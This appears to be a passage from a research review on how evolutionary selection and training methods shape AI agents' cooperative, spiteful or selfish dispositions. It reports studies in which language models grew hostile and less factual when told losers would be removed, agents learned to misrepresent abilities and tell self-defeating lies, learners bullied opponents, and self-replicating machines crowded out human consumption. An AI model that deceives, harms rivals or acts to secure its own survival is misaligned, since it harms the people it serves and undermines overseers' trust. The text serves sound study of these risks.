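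Wang and Wu call a type "evolutionarily dominant" if it earns at least as much as any competitor in every stable outcome, whatever the competitor's share of the population. Alger and Weibull tested types only against rare newcomers.

Selfishness fails this test in the prisoner's dilemma. Two selfish agents can agree only on mutual defection, which earns them 3 each, while types that can sustain cooperation pair up and earn 5 each.

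A type that cares only about the pair's total payoff can fail too. In one of Wang and Wu's examples, the highest total is 10, split into 8 for one player and 2 for the other. An agent of this type accepts the 2, so a partner that values its own payoff as well as the total can keep taking the 8.

With visible preferences, two kinds of type are dominant in every game:

- A "morally constrained selfish" agent wants efficient play first and, given that, the highest payoff for itself. If it gets less than half of the best total, it can leave with another of its kind and take turns in the better role.
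- A "parochial efficient" agent gets utility only from partners of its own type. With them, it maximises the joint payoff.

When preferences are hidden, agents see only labels, which may give some information about each other's types. A morally constrained selfish agent with the smaller share would like to find another of its type. But an agent with the right label may be a different type that accepts the offer and then breaks the agreement. If this is likely enough, the first agent stays with its current partner. Wang and Wu prove that the morally constrained selfish type can be outcompeted whenever there is only one efficient pair of roles and that pair gives the two players unequal payoffs. A parochial agent gets no utility from outsiders, so it has nothing to lose by leaving, and its type remains dominant in every game.

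Alger and Weibull took σ as given, whereas here the preferences themselves produce the sorting. No type that simply adds a fixed fraction of its partner's payoff to its own is dominant in every game. The moral part also differs from that of homo moralis. It is based on what would be best for the pair, which may require the partners to do different things, whereas homo moralis judges an action by what would happen if both took it.

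Under these conditions, agents do best if they cooperate fully inside their group and give no weight to anyone outside it. But cooperative types need not favour their own kind. Wang and Wu also construct a population with two equally common types that each prefer the other as partners. The two types cooperate with each other, and no small group of newcomers earns more. All these results assume that searching for partners does not reduce an agent's payoff and that the population has already reached a stable matching, so they may not hold in a small or fast-changing population. Experimenters can sort agents more crudely by grouping them according to how cooperatively they have behaved.

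### An AI that can only cooperate

A visible constraint on an agent's actions may serve the same purpose as a visible preference. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, study people who choose an AI agent to act for them in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a random partner. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI lets its user choose either move. Both cost the same, and players see each other's choice of AI before anyone with an unconstrained AI chooses a move.

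The population contains selfish people and conditional cooperators, who get an extra benefit from mutual cooperation. Nobody can see which type a partner is. With the payoffs used here and an extra benefit of 3, a conditional cooperator values mutual cooperation at 8, compared with 7 for exploiting a cooperator. Without any AI, a conditional cooperator will cooperate only if they expect at least half of all partners to cooperate. If conditional cooperators make up less than half of the population, everyone defects and earns 3.

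The moral AI changes this. Suppose conditional cooperators with unconstrained AIs defect against each other because they expect defection. One who switches to the moral AI makes it safe for the others to cooperate, and so gets 8 instead of 3 against them. Against a selfish partner, the switch lowers the payoff from 3 to 2. Because the possible gain is five points and the possible loss is one, adoption starts once conditional cooperators exceed one sixth of the population. Selfish people never adopt the moral AI. Some conditional cooperators also keep the unconstrained AI, since it lets them cooperate with adopters and protect themselves from everyone else.

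The next table applies Ao and Wu's formulas to these payoffs. Both payoff columns exclude the extra benefit, since selection acts only on material payoffs.

| Conditional cooperators in population | Share of them using the moral AI | Their average payoff | Selfish people's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 3.31 | 4.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 3.10 | 3.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 2.98 | 3.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 3 | 3 |

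When conditional cooperators make up 40% of the population, both they and selfish people earn more than the 3 they would get without the AI. But selfish people gain more, because they can exploit anyone whose AI has to cooperate. Conditional cooperators therefore become rarer and the moral AI becomes less attractive, until nobody uses it and everyone defects again. By then, conditional cooperators have fallen to about 17% of the population. Without the moral AI, both types would have kept earning 3 and the share would have stayed at 40%.

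Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, also expects competition to work against constrained AIs, but for a different reason from Ao and Wu. In their model, people value the moral AI for its constraint, and demand disappears because those people become rarer.

Ao and Wu then relax three assumptions.

Imperfect visibility makes the decline stop earlier. If players see their partner's AI only half the time, the moral AI brings in less cooperation but exposes its user just as much. With these payoffs, people stop adopting it when conditional cooperators fall to a third of the population, so more of them remain. (Ao and Wu's full solution requires visibility above one third here.)

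A constraint that occasionally leaves the user free to choose has the opposite effect. Suppose the moral AI does this one time in five, and partners know this but can't see when it happens. They still cooperate with it, and its user can sometimes avoid being exploited. The AI therefore stays attractive for longer, and conditional cooperators fall to one seventh of the population. Ao and Wu prove this only for small probabilities of leaving the user free, and an AI that never bound its user would not be a commitment.

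The right to refuse an interaction can remove the selection against cooperators. In one equilibrium, everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people adopt it too, because otherwise nobody would deal with them, and both types earn 5. But there can be other equilibria. Suppose refusing leaves both players with 2.5 and conditional cooperators are 10% of the population. The cooperators may all adopt the moral AI and refuse unconstrained partners, while selfish people deal with each other. Cooperators then average 2.75 and selfish people 2.95, so selection works against cooperators. Without the right to refuse, nobody would have adopted the moral AI at this share. Cooperators don't earn more than selfish people in any equilibrium.

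In this model, selection acts on the human users, and AI adoption adjusts immediately. Human preferences probably change far more slowly than AI products, so the decline is better read as a selection pressure than as a forecast. The pressure could work faster if the conditional cooperators were AI agents that developers replaced according to their scores.

### Machines that make machines

AI systems may also help produce their own successors. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model an economy in which each machine's software determines how much of its output goes into new machines and how much into goods for people. The new machines carry the same software, so a small error that shifts output towards machines is copied faster.

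If buyers can read the software perfectly, machines that make too many machines fetch a low price, so firms use them less and they disappear. This protection fails if buyers have to rely on even a slightly noisy measure of output. A small error in the software gives it a reproductive advantage roughly proportional to the error's size, but the market penalty shrinks much faster as errors get smaller. Small enough errors therefore always spread, and others can build on them. In the only stable outcome, machines produce nothing but machines and human consumption falls to zero.

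This result is much harsher than that of Dekel and colleagues, who found that nearly perfect visibility is enough to favour efficient play. One likely reason is that Ely and Szentes allow mutants arbitrarily close to the original, whereas a player in a game with a few fixed moves either defects or doesn't. Ely and Szentes also assume that the software copies itself into each generation. This assumption would not hold if developers tested each new model and rebuilt it from a specification, at least as long as they didn't leave that work to the models.

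### What AI agents can see of each other

Identity cards are the simplest form of visibility. The Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between AI agents, requires each agent to provide a card with its identity, provider, version and capabilities. Ao and Wu note that such a card does not certify how the agent will behave. The card is more like Wang and Wu's labels than a visible preference, and its usefulness depends on how well partners know the past behavior of the model it names. If anyone could forge a card, it would be open to the same mimicry as Robson's handshake.

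Agents that can read each other's code can cooperate with less risk of being exploited. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which players submit programs that can read each other. A program can cooperate if the other program is identical to it and defect otherwise. Two copies get 5 each, while a defector that meets one gets only 3. The moral AI in Ao and Wu's model lacks this protection because it has to cooperate with everyone. However, a harmless change to one program would end cooperation between copies. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) studied programs that simulate each other instead of checking for identical text. Neural networks are harder to use this way, because a partner that has a network's weights may still be unable to predict what the network will do.

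Many agents will have neither a reliable card nor readable code. Their writing may still suggest which model they use, since recent studies have found stylistic fingerprints that distinguish one language model's output from another's. Ao and Wu treat this as a case of imperfect visibility. Identifying a partner's model doesn't reveal its instructions, however, and two users may give the same model opposite ones.

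## Models of relative success: when harming others pays

A visibly aggressive agent gains when others yield to it. Harming others can also benefit an agent even if nobody reacts, provided that success is relative, such as when a developer keeps only the higher scorers in a pool.

### One mutant among N agents

Alger and Weibull assumed a population so large that one individual cannot noticeably change the average. Suppose instead that there are only N agents, who meet in random pairs, and that one of them is a mutant. It never meets its own type, because there is no other mutant to meet. A resident meets another resident with probability (N − 2)/(N − 1) and the mutant with probability 1/(N − 1). The index of assortativity is the resident's chance of meeting a resident minus the mutant's chance of meeting one:

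σ = (N − 2)/(N − 1) − 1 = −1/(N − 1)

The index is negative because everything the mutant does to its partners falls on residents. The condition for the mutant to spread follows in three steps:

1. If residents play x and the mutant plays y, the mutant earns π(y, x).
2. A resident earns π(x, x) against other residents and π(x, y) against the mutant, so it averages π(x, x) · (N − 2)/(N − 1) + π(x, y)/(N − 1).
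3. The mutant spreads if it earns more than this. Rearranging gives π(y, x) − π(x, y)/(N − 1) > π(x, x) − π(x, x)/(N − 1).

Each side is a player's own payoff minus 1/(N − 1) times its opponent's payoff. Selection therefore favours what an agent would do if it put a weight of −1/(N − 1) on its opponent's payoff, which is how economists represent spite. With two agents the weight is −1, so only the difference between their payoffs matters. The weight shrinks towards zero as the population grows.

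Suppose the mutant can pay 1 to cost its opponent 3, and no resident does this.

| Agents in the pool | Mutant's loss | Average resident's loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Spreads |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | Spreads |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Neutral |
| 5 | 1 | 0.75 | Declines |
| 50 | 1 | 0.06 | Declines |

If the habit takes over a pool of three, every agent loses 4 points per meeting and none is ahead. In a pool of 50, a realistic size for population-based training, harming another raises an agent's relative success only if it destroys more than 49 points for each point the agent gives up. Harm that requires giving up nothing raises relative success in a pool of any size, though only slightly in a large one.

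The relevant N is the number of agents who both play each other and compete for the same places. If a developer sorts 50 agents into groups of three and overwrites the two losers in each group with the winner, N is 3. An unlimited population can produce the same pressure if each agent is compared only with the partners it meets. Morgan and Steiglitz modelled this in 2003, and *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) summarises their equation. In it, a type's growth depends on its lead over those partners, so N is effectively 2.

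### Is it really spite?

The idea goes back to Hamilton, who in papers of 1970 and 1971 measured relatedness against the average of the whole population, including the actor. On that measure, everyone else in a population of N has a relatedness to the actor of −1/(N − 1), slightly below average, so selection can favour harming them at random if N is small. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the standard definition of evolutionary stability to finite populations. He found that a stable player acts both to raise its own payoff and to lower its competitors', and does so more strongly in smaller populations. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, applied his concept to small sets of players such as neighbouring countries. They found that players with evolved preferences would fight rather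 than accept some peaceful divisions that they would accept in the ordinary equilibrium.

In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) accept the mathematics but call the behaviour selfishness rather than spite. In the pool of three, the mutant loses 1 while its rivals lose 1.5 on average, so it leaves more descendants than it would have by behaving well. Patel and colleagues reserve "spite" for harm that lowers the actor's own reproductive success. Such harm can evolve only if the actor directs it at individuals less similar to itself than those who benefit.

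The distinction matters for AI agents, which often have copies. Suppose a pool of 50 agents includes several copies of one agent, and each copy can give up 1 point to make an opponent lose 3. If the copies harm everyone they meet, including each other, they fall behind however many of them there are. If they recognise each other and harm only strangers, they pull ahead once there are 13 of them, just over a quarter of the pool. Each harmful act still sets back the agent that commits it, but benefits its copies. Population-based training fills a pool with copies of its winners, so an agent of this type could reach 13 copies, although it would need luck or some other advantage to do so.

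Biologists define spite by its effects on reproduction, but when people ask whether an AI is spiteful, they are usually asking about its motive. An agent that harms its rivals in training may want them to fail, or it may only want to rank higher.

### Rivals in one game and averages across many

Whether a relative score rewards harm depends on whose results enter the comparison. Suppose four agents play a game, and each is rewarded with its own score minus the average of all four. An agent that gives up 1 point to reduce another player's score by 3 lowers both its own score and the average by 1, so it breaks even. With three players, it would gain. *Competitive Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Thinking* (2019) deliberately builds this rivalry into the reward by subtracting a multiple of the other agents' average reward. When the agent's own reward and the others'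 average have equal weight, the same action again breaks even with four players.

Now suppose the four agents play four separate games, each against an outside opponent, and the trainer again subtracts the average of the four agents' scores. An agent that harms its opponent lowers its own score by 1 and the average by 1/4, so it ends up worse off by 3/4. The opponent's loss of 3 doesn't enter the average. Policy-gradient methods often subtract an average like this to make learning steadier, as do the group-relative baselines common in language-model training. Subtracting it doesn't make the agents rivals, because none of them can affect another's score. They would be rivals again if the trainer averaged over both sides of the same game.

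### Four routes to a spiteful AI

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) worry about spite because a spiteful agent values the other side's losses, and so finds a destructive conflict less bad than other agents do. They also expect an AI's preferences to outlast its other features, because agents tend to protect their preferences from change. They describe four ways training might produce spite.

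If training selects on relative success, for example by keeping only the highest scorer, then "harm the others" is a simple goal that reliably leads to high scores, and an agent may come to value it for its own sake. Zero-sum games create the same pressure.

Spite can also work as a commitment device, when others give way because they see that an agent would accept losses in a conflict. Possajennikov (2000), in *On the evolutionary stability of altruistic and spiteful preferences*, calculated how much spite or altruism is stable among agents who know each other's preferences and add some multiple of the other's payoff to their own. For the rival firms described earlier, the stable weight on the other's payoff is about −0.29, and each firm earns 91.5 instead of the 100 that selfish firms earn. In the joint project, the stable weight is +0.67, and each partner earns 151 instead of 100. These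 results do not depend on population size.

DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton (2022), in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, point out that such models leave out agents that fix an amount in advance regardless of what the other wants, so nobody can extract concessions from them. When these agents are included, spite and altruism are no longer the only stable outcomes in these games. If working out a best reply carries even a tiny penalty, the only stable agent is one that always chooses the amount two selfish players would settle on.

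The conclusion changes again when agents play several games and are penalized for every separate response they learn. A single general preference can then incur a smaller penalty than a list of fixed moves. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten agents that divided their time between two games. When one game involved strong harm to the other player and the second involved mild benefits, spite became dominant once the harmful game made up about a tenth of play, and increasing that share further hardly strengthened it. The reverse mixture produced altruism just as easily. When the two games were equally strong and equally common, the populations leaned towards altruism.

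These simulations needed a penalty for each learned response 200 times as large as the penalty for working out a best reply, and DiGiovanni and colleagues admit that this may look unrealistically large. A single network that trains on many games might face similar pressure towards one general rule, but how much is unknown. If the model is right, a developer could not dismiss a few viciously competitive tasks just because most of the training mix is harmless.

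A model could become willing to harm others by imitating people, even with no other agents in training. If it learns from human demonstrations, it may copy people who retaliate even when retaliating does them no good. Human negotiators also tend to overestimate how much one side's gain is the other's loss, and a model could learn the same bias.

Finally, a useful habit of punishment may generalise badly. Training might produce agents that cooperate until someone defects and then punish forever. If nobody defects, the punishment never happens, so training never penalises its harshness. Macé and colleagues see a possible parallel in human revenge, which often seems to have little to do with deterrence. In economic games, for example, people retaliate against partners they know they will not meet again.

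### Removing the incentive

Macé and colleagues suggest that developers could select agents on absolute performance, reward them somewhat for benefiting others, and search for situations that provoke spite in order to penalise it. They also suggest replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and dropping games in which aggression makes others back down. When training agents by imitation, developers could filter the data and tell human demonstrators how to behave in conflicts.

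Replacing zero-sum games could mean losing the reasoning gains they produce. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models by self-play on two-player zero-sum language games and found that the reasoning they learned transferred broadly. *GameSmith* (2026) scales up this kind of training with synthesised games. Two-player zero-sum games are the case N = 2, in which wanting to win and wanting the opponent to lose lead to the same moves.

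The incentive to harm others is easier to remove when it comes from ranking. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld considers tournaments in which every strategy plays every other and the organisers reward the top places. Suppose players occasionally get a chance to lower their opponent's score by 100 points, undetected and at no loss to themselves. A player has a reason to do this if it cares about rank, but not if it cares only about its own points.

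Oesterheld's solution is to split the entrants into two groups at random. Members of group A play only members of group B, and the organisers rank each group separately. Entrants are never ranked against their opponents, so they gain nothing by lowering an opponent's score. The results are noisier, because in a field of 40 each strategy meets 20 opponents instead of 39. The incentive to harm opponents can also return if outsiders merge the two lists and treat the highest scorer as the real winner, so he suggests publishing less detailed scores. A training pool could use the same design if agents replace only members of their own group.

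Oesterheld guesses that spite has mattered little in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, because players have few ways to hurt an opponent without losing many points themselves. The incentive to harm others also weakens as the number of entrants grows, as in the calculation above, unless only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and they can recognise each other. In that case, their match is effectively zero-sum however many others take part.

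Reducing spite might also weaken an AI in bargaining. A rival that knows the AI will not accept losses to hurt the rival may offer worse terms, and an AI that shares human values would then do worse against one that does not. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because rivals may not know what shaped the AI's preferences or may already be committed. They also think their changes matter most when developers have failed to give the AI the right goals, in which case its bargaining losses are less of a concern. Overall, they consider reducing spite only moderately more likely to help than to harm.

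The first part of this reply also weakens one of the reasons for concern. If rivals can't detect a change in an AI's spitefulness, spite is of little use as a commitment device, and training is less likely to select it for that purpose. The other three routes don't depend on rivals detecting spite, so the case for the changes rests mainly on them. A harder problem is that developers sometimes want agents to punish bad behaviour, and nobody yet has a good test for whether an agent is punishing others to deter them or because it enjoys their losses.

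### Experiments on spite in AI agents

A direct experiment would train two similar pools of agents, rewarding agents in one pool for their own score and agents in the other for their lead over the rest. It would then offer every agent a chance to give up 1 point to destroy 3 of a stranger's points, in a setting where only the agent's own points count. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this, so there is almost no direct evidence about trained spite. The closest studies mostly prompt models that have already been trained.

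In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) gave eight language models a choice between ways of dividing points with a peer. In one set of options, a model could take 5 and leave the peer 7, or take 4 and leave the peer 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 consistently chose the second, giving up one point and leaving the peer with six fewer. Llama 4 Maverick went further and chose options that heavily penalized the peer and reduced its own points. But the prompt described the task as an evaluation and told the models whether they were ahead or behind, so they may have inferred that rank mattered. The paper's classification of the models is also shaky. With another set of options, Mistral Small made the same choice as Claude and DeepSeek, yet Ramamoorthy and colleagues call Mistral cooperative and suspect the other two of hiding competitiveness behind ethical language.

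Telling models that their survival is at stake makes them more hostile. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, told four leading models that only one could win a debate and that losers would be removed from the platform. On persuasion tasks, a score for boasting, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery rose from 0.27 to 1.18, and factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26. A fair judge who commented on the quality of each proposal brought this score down to 0.71. The models may have attacked rivals only because it looked like a way to win, so this is better evidence of competitiveness than of spite.

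Other harmful behaviour is either profitable or hard to interpret. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reviews a study in which agents bidding for contracts learned to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) counted lies that lowered both the liar's payoff and the group's welfare, which might come from either spite or miscalculation. The average rate of such lies across six games ranged from 3% for GPT-5 to 14% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and rates were highest in a game about overfishing.

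Adversarial training, which rewards one agent when the other fails, comes closest to training an agent to harm others even when this also harms itself. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) explains that in cooperative games, the adversary can learn to sabotage its own interests in the underlying game to make its partner fail. Because the training objective directly rewards this behavior, it is not evidence that relative scoring would give an agent a disposition to harm others, or that such a disposition would last after the objective changed.

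## Analysis of learning rules: what self-play rewards

The most common training methods lead to defection in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, even when an agent's only partner is its own copy. Homo moralis is stable when κ equals σ, but self-play with these methods does not amount to σ = 1 and so does not produce Kantians.

### Own slope and partner slope

The calculation below comes from no published source, though each step is elementary. Call the average payoff from cooperating with probability x against a partner that cooperates with probability y V(x, y). In the game with payoffs 7, 5, 3 and 2 it is, as before,

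V(x, y) = 3 − x + 4y − xy

The own slope is the rate at which V changes with x while y stays fixed. It equals −1 − y, which is negative for every y, so an agent that treats its partner's behavior as fixed always gains by cooperating less. The partner slope is the rate at which V changes with y while x stays fixed. It equals 4 − x, which is always positive, so an agent always gains if its partner cooperates more.

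In self-play one network plays both sides, so x and y are equal and any change to the network moves both. The network's payoff against itself therefore changes at a rate equal to the sum of the two slopes, 3 − 2x, which is positive from x = 0 to x = 1. This total slope always points towards cooperation, even though the own slope always points towards defection in the same game with the same partner.

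An ordinary policy gradient follows the own slope, because it credits one player's reward to that player's moves and treats the copy on the other side as part of the environment. Applying the same update for the other player also pushes x down. If a network starts out cooperating, its payoff falls from 5 to 3 during training, even though each update looks like an improvement when the other copy's behavior is held fixed.

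Suppose the network cooperates with probability 0.5, which earns it 4.25 against itself. A network that cooperated with probability 0.6 would earn only 4.10 against the current one, so the policy gradient moves away from that change. But if the partner changed too, both would earn 4.44. A method that alters the whole network and then scores it against itself would keep the change.

Homo moralis lies between the two. At x = y, the slope of its objective is the agent's own slope plus κ times the partner slope. Setting this to zero gives a cooperation probability of (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ), as before. A policy gradient on an agent's own reward thus corresponds to κ = 0, no matter how often the agent plays against itself.

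### Moves meet at random

Playing against a copy doesn't count as assortative matching under a policy gradient, because the gradient tries out single moves, while σ in Alger and Weibull's theorem describes meetings between whole types. The two copies draw their moves independently, so a cooperative move is no more likely than a defection to meet cooperation, which makes σ zero among moves.

The mathematics of evolution supports this reading. In the replicator equation, the standard model of a randomly mixing population, a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) collects proofs that the same equation describes individual learners. Börgers and Sarin proved one in 1997 for an agent whose payoffs u lie between 0 and 1. After each move, the agent raises that move's probability π by αu(1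 − π), where α is a small step size. As α shrinks, the agent's probabilities follow the replicator equation over any fixed stretch of time. In self-play, the agent's probability of cooperating then declines along the same path as the share of cooperators in a population that pairs at random.

Policy gradients are closely related to this rule. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the update for symmetric games: each move's raw score changes by its probability times the gap between its payoff and the average. The softmax function then turns the raw scores into probabilities, which slows changes to moves that have become rare. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, 2019) showed that standard policy gradients can perform poorly when the environment shifts even mildly, and that a one-line change that skips the softmax step restores the replicator equation. The direction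 of learning is the same either way, but if cooperation has dropped to one move in a hundred, softmax makes its return very roughly a hundred times slower than under the replicator equation, even after partners have begun to reward it.

Exploration can also sustain some cooperation. Garrido-Merchán gives a version of the equation for learners that keep experimenting at a constant "temperature", which pulls them towards using all moves equally. At a temperature of 1, such a learner would settle on cooperating about 23% of the time in the game above. This cooperation would vanish if the temperature dropped to zero, though an observer might mistake it for a remnant of goodwill.

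If both copies used the same random numbers, they would always make the same move, earning 5 each when they cooperated and 3 each when they defected. σ among moves would then be 1, and an ordinary policy gradient would learn to cooperate.

### Where common algorithms fall

The same calculation sorts several training methods.

| Training method | Slope it follows | Result in this game |
|---|---|---|
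| Policy gradient on own reward, with any partner | Own | Defection |
| Policy gradient on the pair's summed reward | Own + partner | Cooperation |
| Evolution strategies, altered network plays the unaltered one | Own | Defection |
| Evolution strategies, altered network plays itself | Own + partner | Cooperation |
| Replacement in a pool of N, random pairs | Own − partner/(N − 1) | Defection |
| Replacement in a large pool, fraction p of games against copies | Own + p × partner | Cooperation with probability (4p − 1)/(1 + p), for p from 1/4 to 2/3 |

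Independent learners, each with its own network and its own reward, belong in the top row with ordinary self-play. Summing the players' rewards changes the result because each move also gets credit for its effect on the partner's reward. When both players cooperate half the time, a cooperative move yields an average combined reward of 9.5, and a defection yields 7.5.

Evolution strategies add random noise to all of a network's parameters, score each altered version, and move the parameters towards the versions that scored well. The choice of opponent during scoring determines what this method rewards, though a developer might see it as a technicality. A similar detail is easy to miss with policy gradients. If the training code multiplies one player's reward by the gradient for the whole exchange, including the copy's moves, it follows the total slope even if the developer never intended to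 train for cooperation.

In population-based training, the two loops can favour opposite behaviour. Even if every ranked game is against a copy, a policy gradient in the inner loop pushes each agent towards defection between rankings, and the ranking can only favour the agents that have moved least. In the experiments by Jaderberg and colleagues, agents trained for long stretches between rankings, which would give the inner loop plenty of time to have this effect. The outer loop would have more influence if it could also change the inner loop's reward.

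Following the total slope doesn't make a network reason like a Kantian. Suppose that in a stag hunt, hunting stag together earns each player 4, hunting hare earns 3, and hunting stag alone earns 1. A policy gradient in self-play reaches stag only if the network starts out hunting stag more than two-thirds of the time. Following the total slope lowers this threshold to one-third, but a network that starts below it still drifts to hare, whereas a pure Kantian would hunt stag from any starting point.

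Persistent exploration makes the hare outcome even more likely. Garrido-Merchán calculates what happens in this stag hunt when agents revise their moves one at a time and usually, but not always, pick the better one. At a moderate level of noise, both agents hunt hare 85% of the time and both hunt stag 12% of the time. As the noise falls, the time both spend hunting hare approaches 100%. More data or a larger network would not help, because the agents settle on the outcome that is most robust to their partner's mistakes.

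Learning along the own slope can also stop short of maximum aggression. Garrido-Merchán works through a contest over a prize worth 2, in which the loser of a fight takes a penalty of 4. Evolution settles at a point where half of all moves are aggressive. Each player then averages 0.5, half of what they would get if everyone shared. Learning along the own slope stops at the same point, while learning along the total slope leads to no aggression at all. A developer who wants less aggression from self-interested learners has to change the prize or the penalty for losing a fight.

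### Learners that put values on actions

Q-learning works differently from a policy gradient. The agent estimates the long-run reward for each action in each situation, updates the estimate after each reward, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies such value-based learners in environments that respond to the agent's policy as well as to its actions.

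They give the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so the experiment shows how each style performs against their current behaviour. It does not show that people will cut in front of a type of car they know is careful. The experiment therefore measures the own slope but misses the policy's effect on everybody else.

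Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, has the same structure. In one version, a predictor sets the rewards according to the agent's probability p of taking only one of two boxes. Taking one box earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5. For any p, taking both earns 5 more, so a learner that compares actions ends up taking both every time. It then earns 5, whereas it would earn 10 if it always took one box.

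Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner explores enough and settles on a policy, that policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that every action it takes is the best one given that the agent follows the policy. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium when both players use them. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, only defection is ratifiable. In a game where two players get 2 each if both choose A and 1 each if both choose B, the ratifiable policies are A, B and one mixture of the two, so a learner could settle on B even though both players would get more from A.

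Bell and colleagues simulated learners playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy, where a loss counted ten times as much as a win. The learners kept cycling between moves, apparently without end, so it makes little sense to ask what stable disposition such training selects for. The proofs also don't cover policy gradients, but the slope calculation gives the answer for them in the one-shot dilemma.

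The result changes if the learner assigns values to whole policies. Such a learner would find that always cooperating earns 5 against a copy and always defecting earns 3. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, shows that repeating whatever has gone best leads to evidential decision theory, which picks the action that would indicate the best outcome. Unlike causal decision theory, it considers what an action reveals about the world as well as what the action causes. Repeating what has worked therefore leads to cooperation with a copy only if the learner's experience includes the copy changing along with it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites Bell and colleagues' result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly.

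### Agents that can see how similar they are

Agents trained on their own reward can still have a reason to cooperate with near-copies of themselves if they can detect them. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies two players who each submit a policy to act for them. Before moving, each policy receives one noisy number that measures how different the two policies are.

In a simple version, each player's policy has a threshold, and the player cooperates if a certain number is at or below it. That number is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, the gap raises the number by 0.1, so that player cooperates 80% of the time and its partner 90%. In the paper's game, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects,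 the defector earns 4 and the cooperator 0. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces the player's payoff from 3 to 2.9, so full cooperation is an equilibrium.

In the 7, 5, 3, 2 game, the same change would raise the player's payoff from 5 to 5.08. The partner's cooperation falls only half as fast as the player's own, so the player's payoff changes at a rate equal to the own slope plus half the partner slope. Cooperation is then stable only up to a probability of two-thirds, the level that homo moralis reaches at κ = 1/2. A similarity signal can therefore substitute for assortment, but how much depends on how sharply partners react to differences.

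With a suitable measure of difference, any outcome that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves can be an equilibrium, including some very unequal outcomes. For a class of symmetric games, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* also proves that the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if the measure meets natural conditions, such as counting copies as the most similar.

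Learning to use the signal is harder. The experiments used neural networks in a more complex one-shot dilemma, where mutual cooperation scores −1 and mutual defection −5. When two randomly initialised networks took turns improving against each other, all 26 runs ended close to mutual defection. Cooperating with similar policies raises a network's score only if its partner already does the same, so neither network could gain by starting.

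A pretraining stage solved much of this problem by training each network to score well both against a copy of itself and against random networks. The copy changed along with the network, so half of this objective followed the total slope. After pretraining, the networks cooperated almost fully. When each then trained only against the other, they unlearned part of this cooperation but kept some of it in 26 of 28 runs. The average score over all 28 runs was about −2.8.

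In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2021) let each agent predict how the other would respond to it and base its own move on that prediction, which makes reciprocity possible in a single round. Yet agents that followed their own slope, which Hutter calls the "naive" gradient, always learned to defect. Starting them close to a reciprocal policy delayed this by only a few hundred steps. Against a near-perfect reciprocator, unconditional cooperation scores slightly higher than reciprocating because it never sets off retaliation. Both agents therefore drifted towards unconditional cooperation, which removed the penalty for defecting.

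Cooperation did last when each agent accounted for how its own parameters would affect its opponent's next learning step, a method called LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness). Two LOLA agents ended up with about 29 points each, where mutual cooperation was worth 30 and mutual defection 10. They also needed transparency, because in the plain 7, 5, 3, 2 game an agent's cooperation makes defection more tempting for its partner, so LOLA's correction would also push towards defection.

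However, learning to shape others, as LOLA agents do, can lead to bullying as well as reciprocity, depending on the game. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Hutter found that an agent with a moderately higher setting for its opponent's learning rate averaged 33 points against 9.8 for its opponent, mostly by going straight until the other learned to yield. When both agents used a cruder approximation with a high setting, they often crashed because each predicted that its own aggression would make the other give way.

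### Reasoning from one's own choice

The learners discussed so far have only repeated actions that were rewarded. An agent could also reason that a copy of itself will probably do whatever it does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that reason this way.

An "embedded" agent holds beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself. It updates these beliefs on its own actions as well as on what it observes, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent updates its beliefs about the world only on what it observes. An embedded agent's plan to cooperate is therefore evidence that similar agents will cooperate. Agents may be similar because they share an origin, as two instances of one base model do, or because they arrived at the same solution separately.

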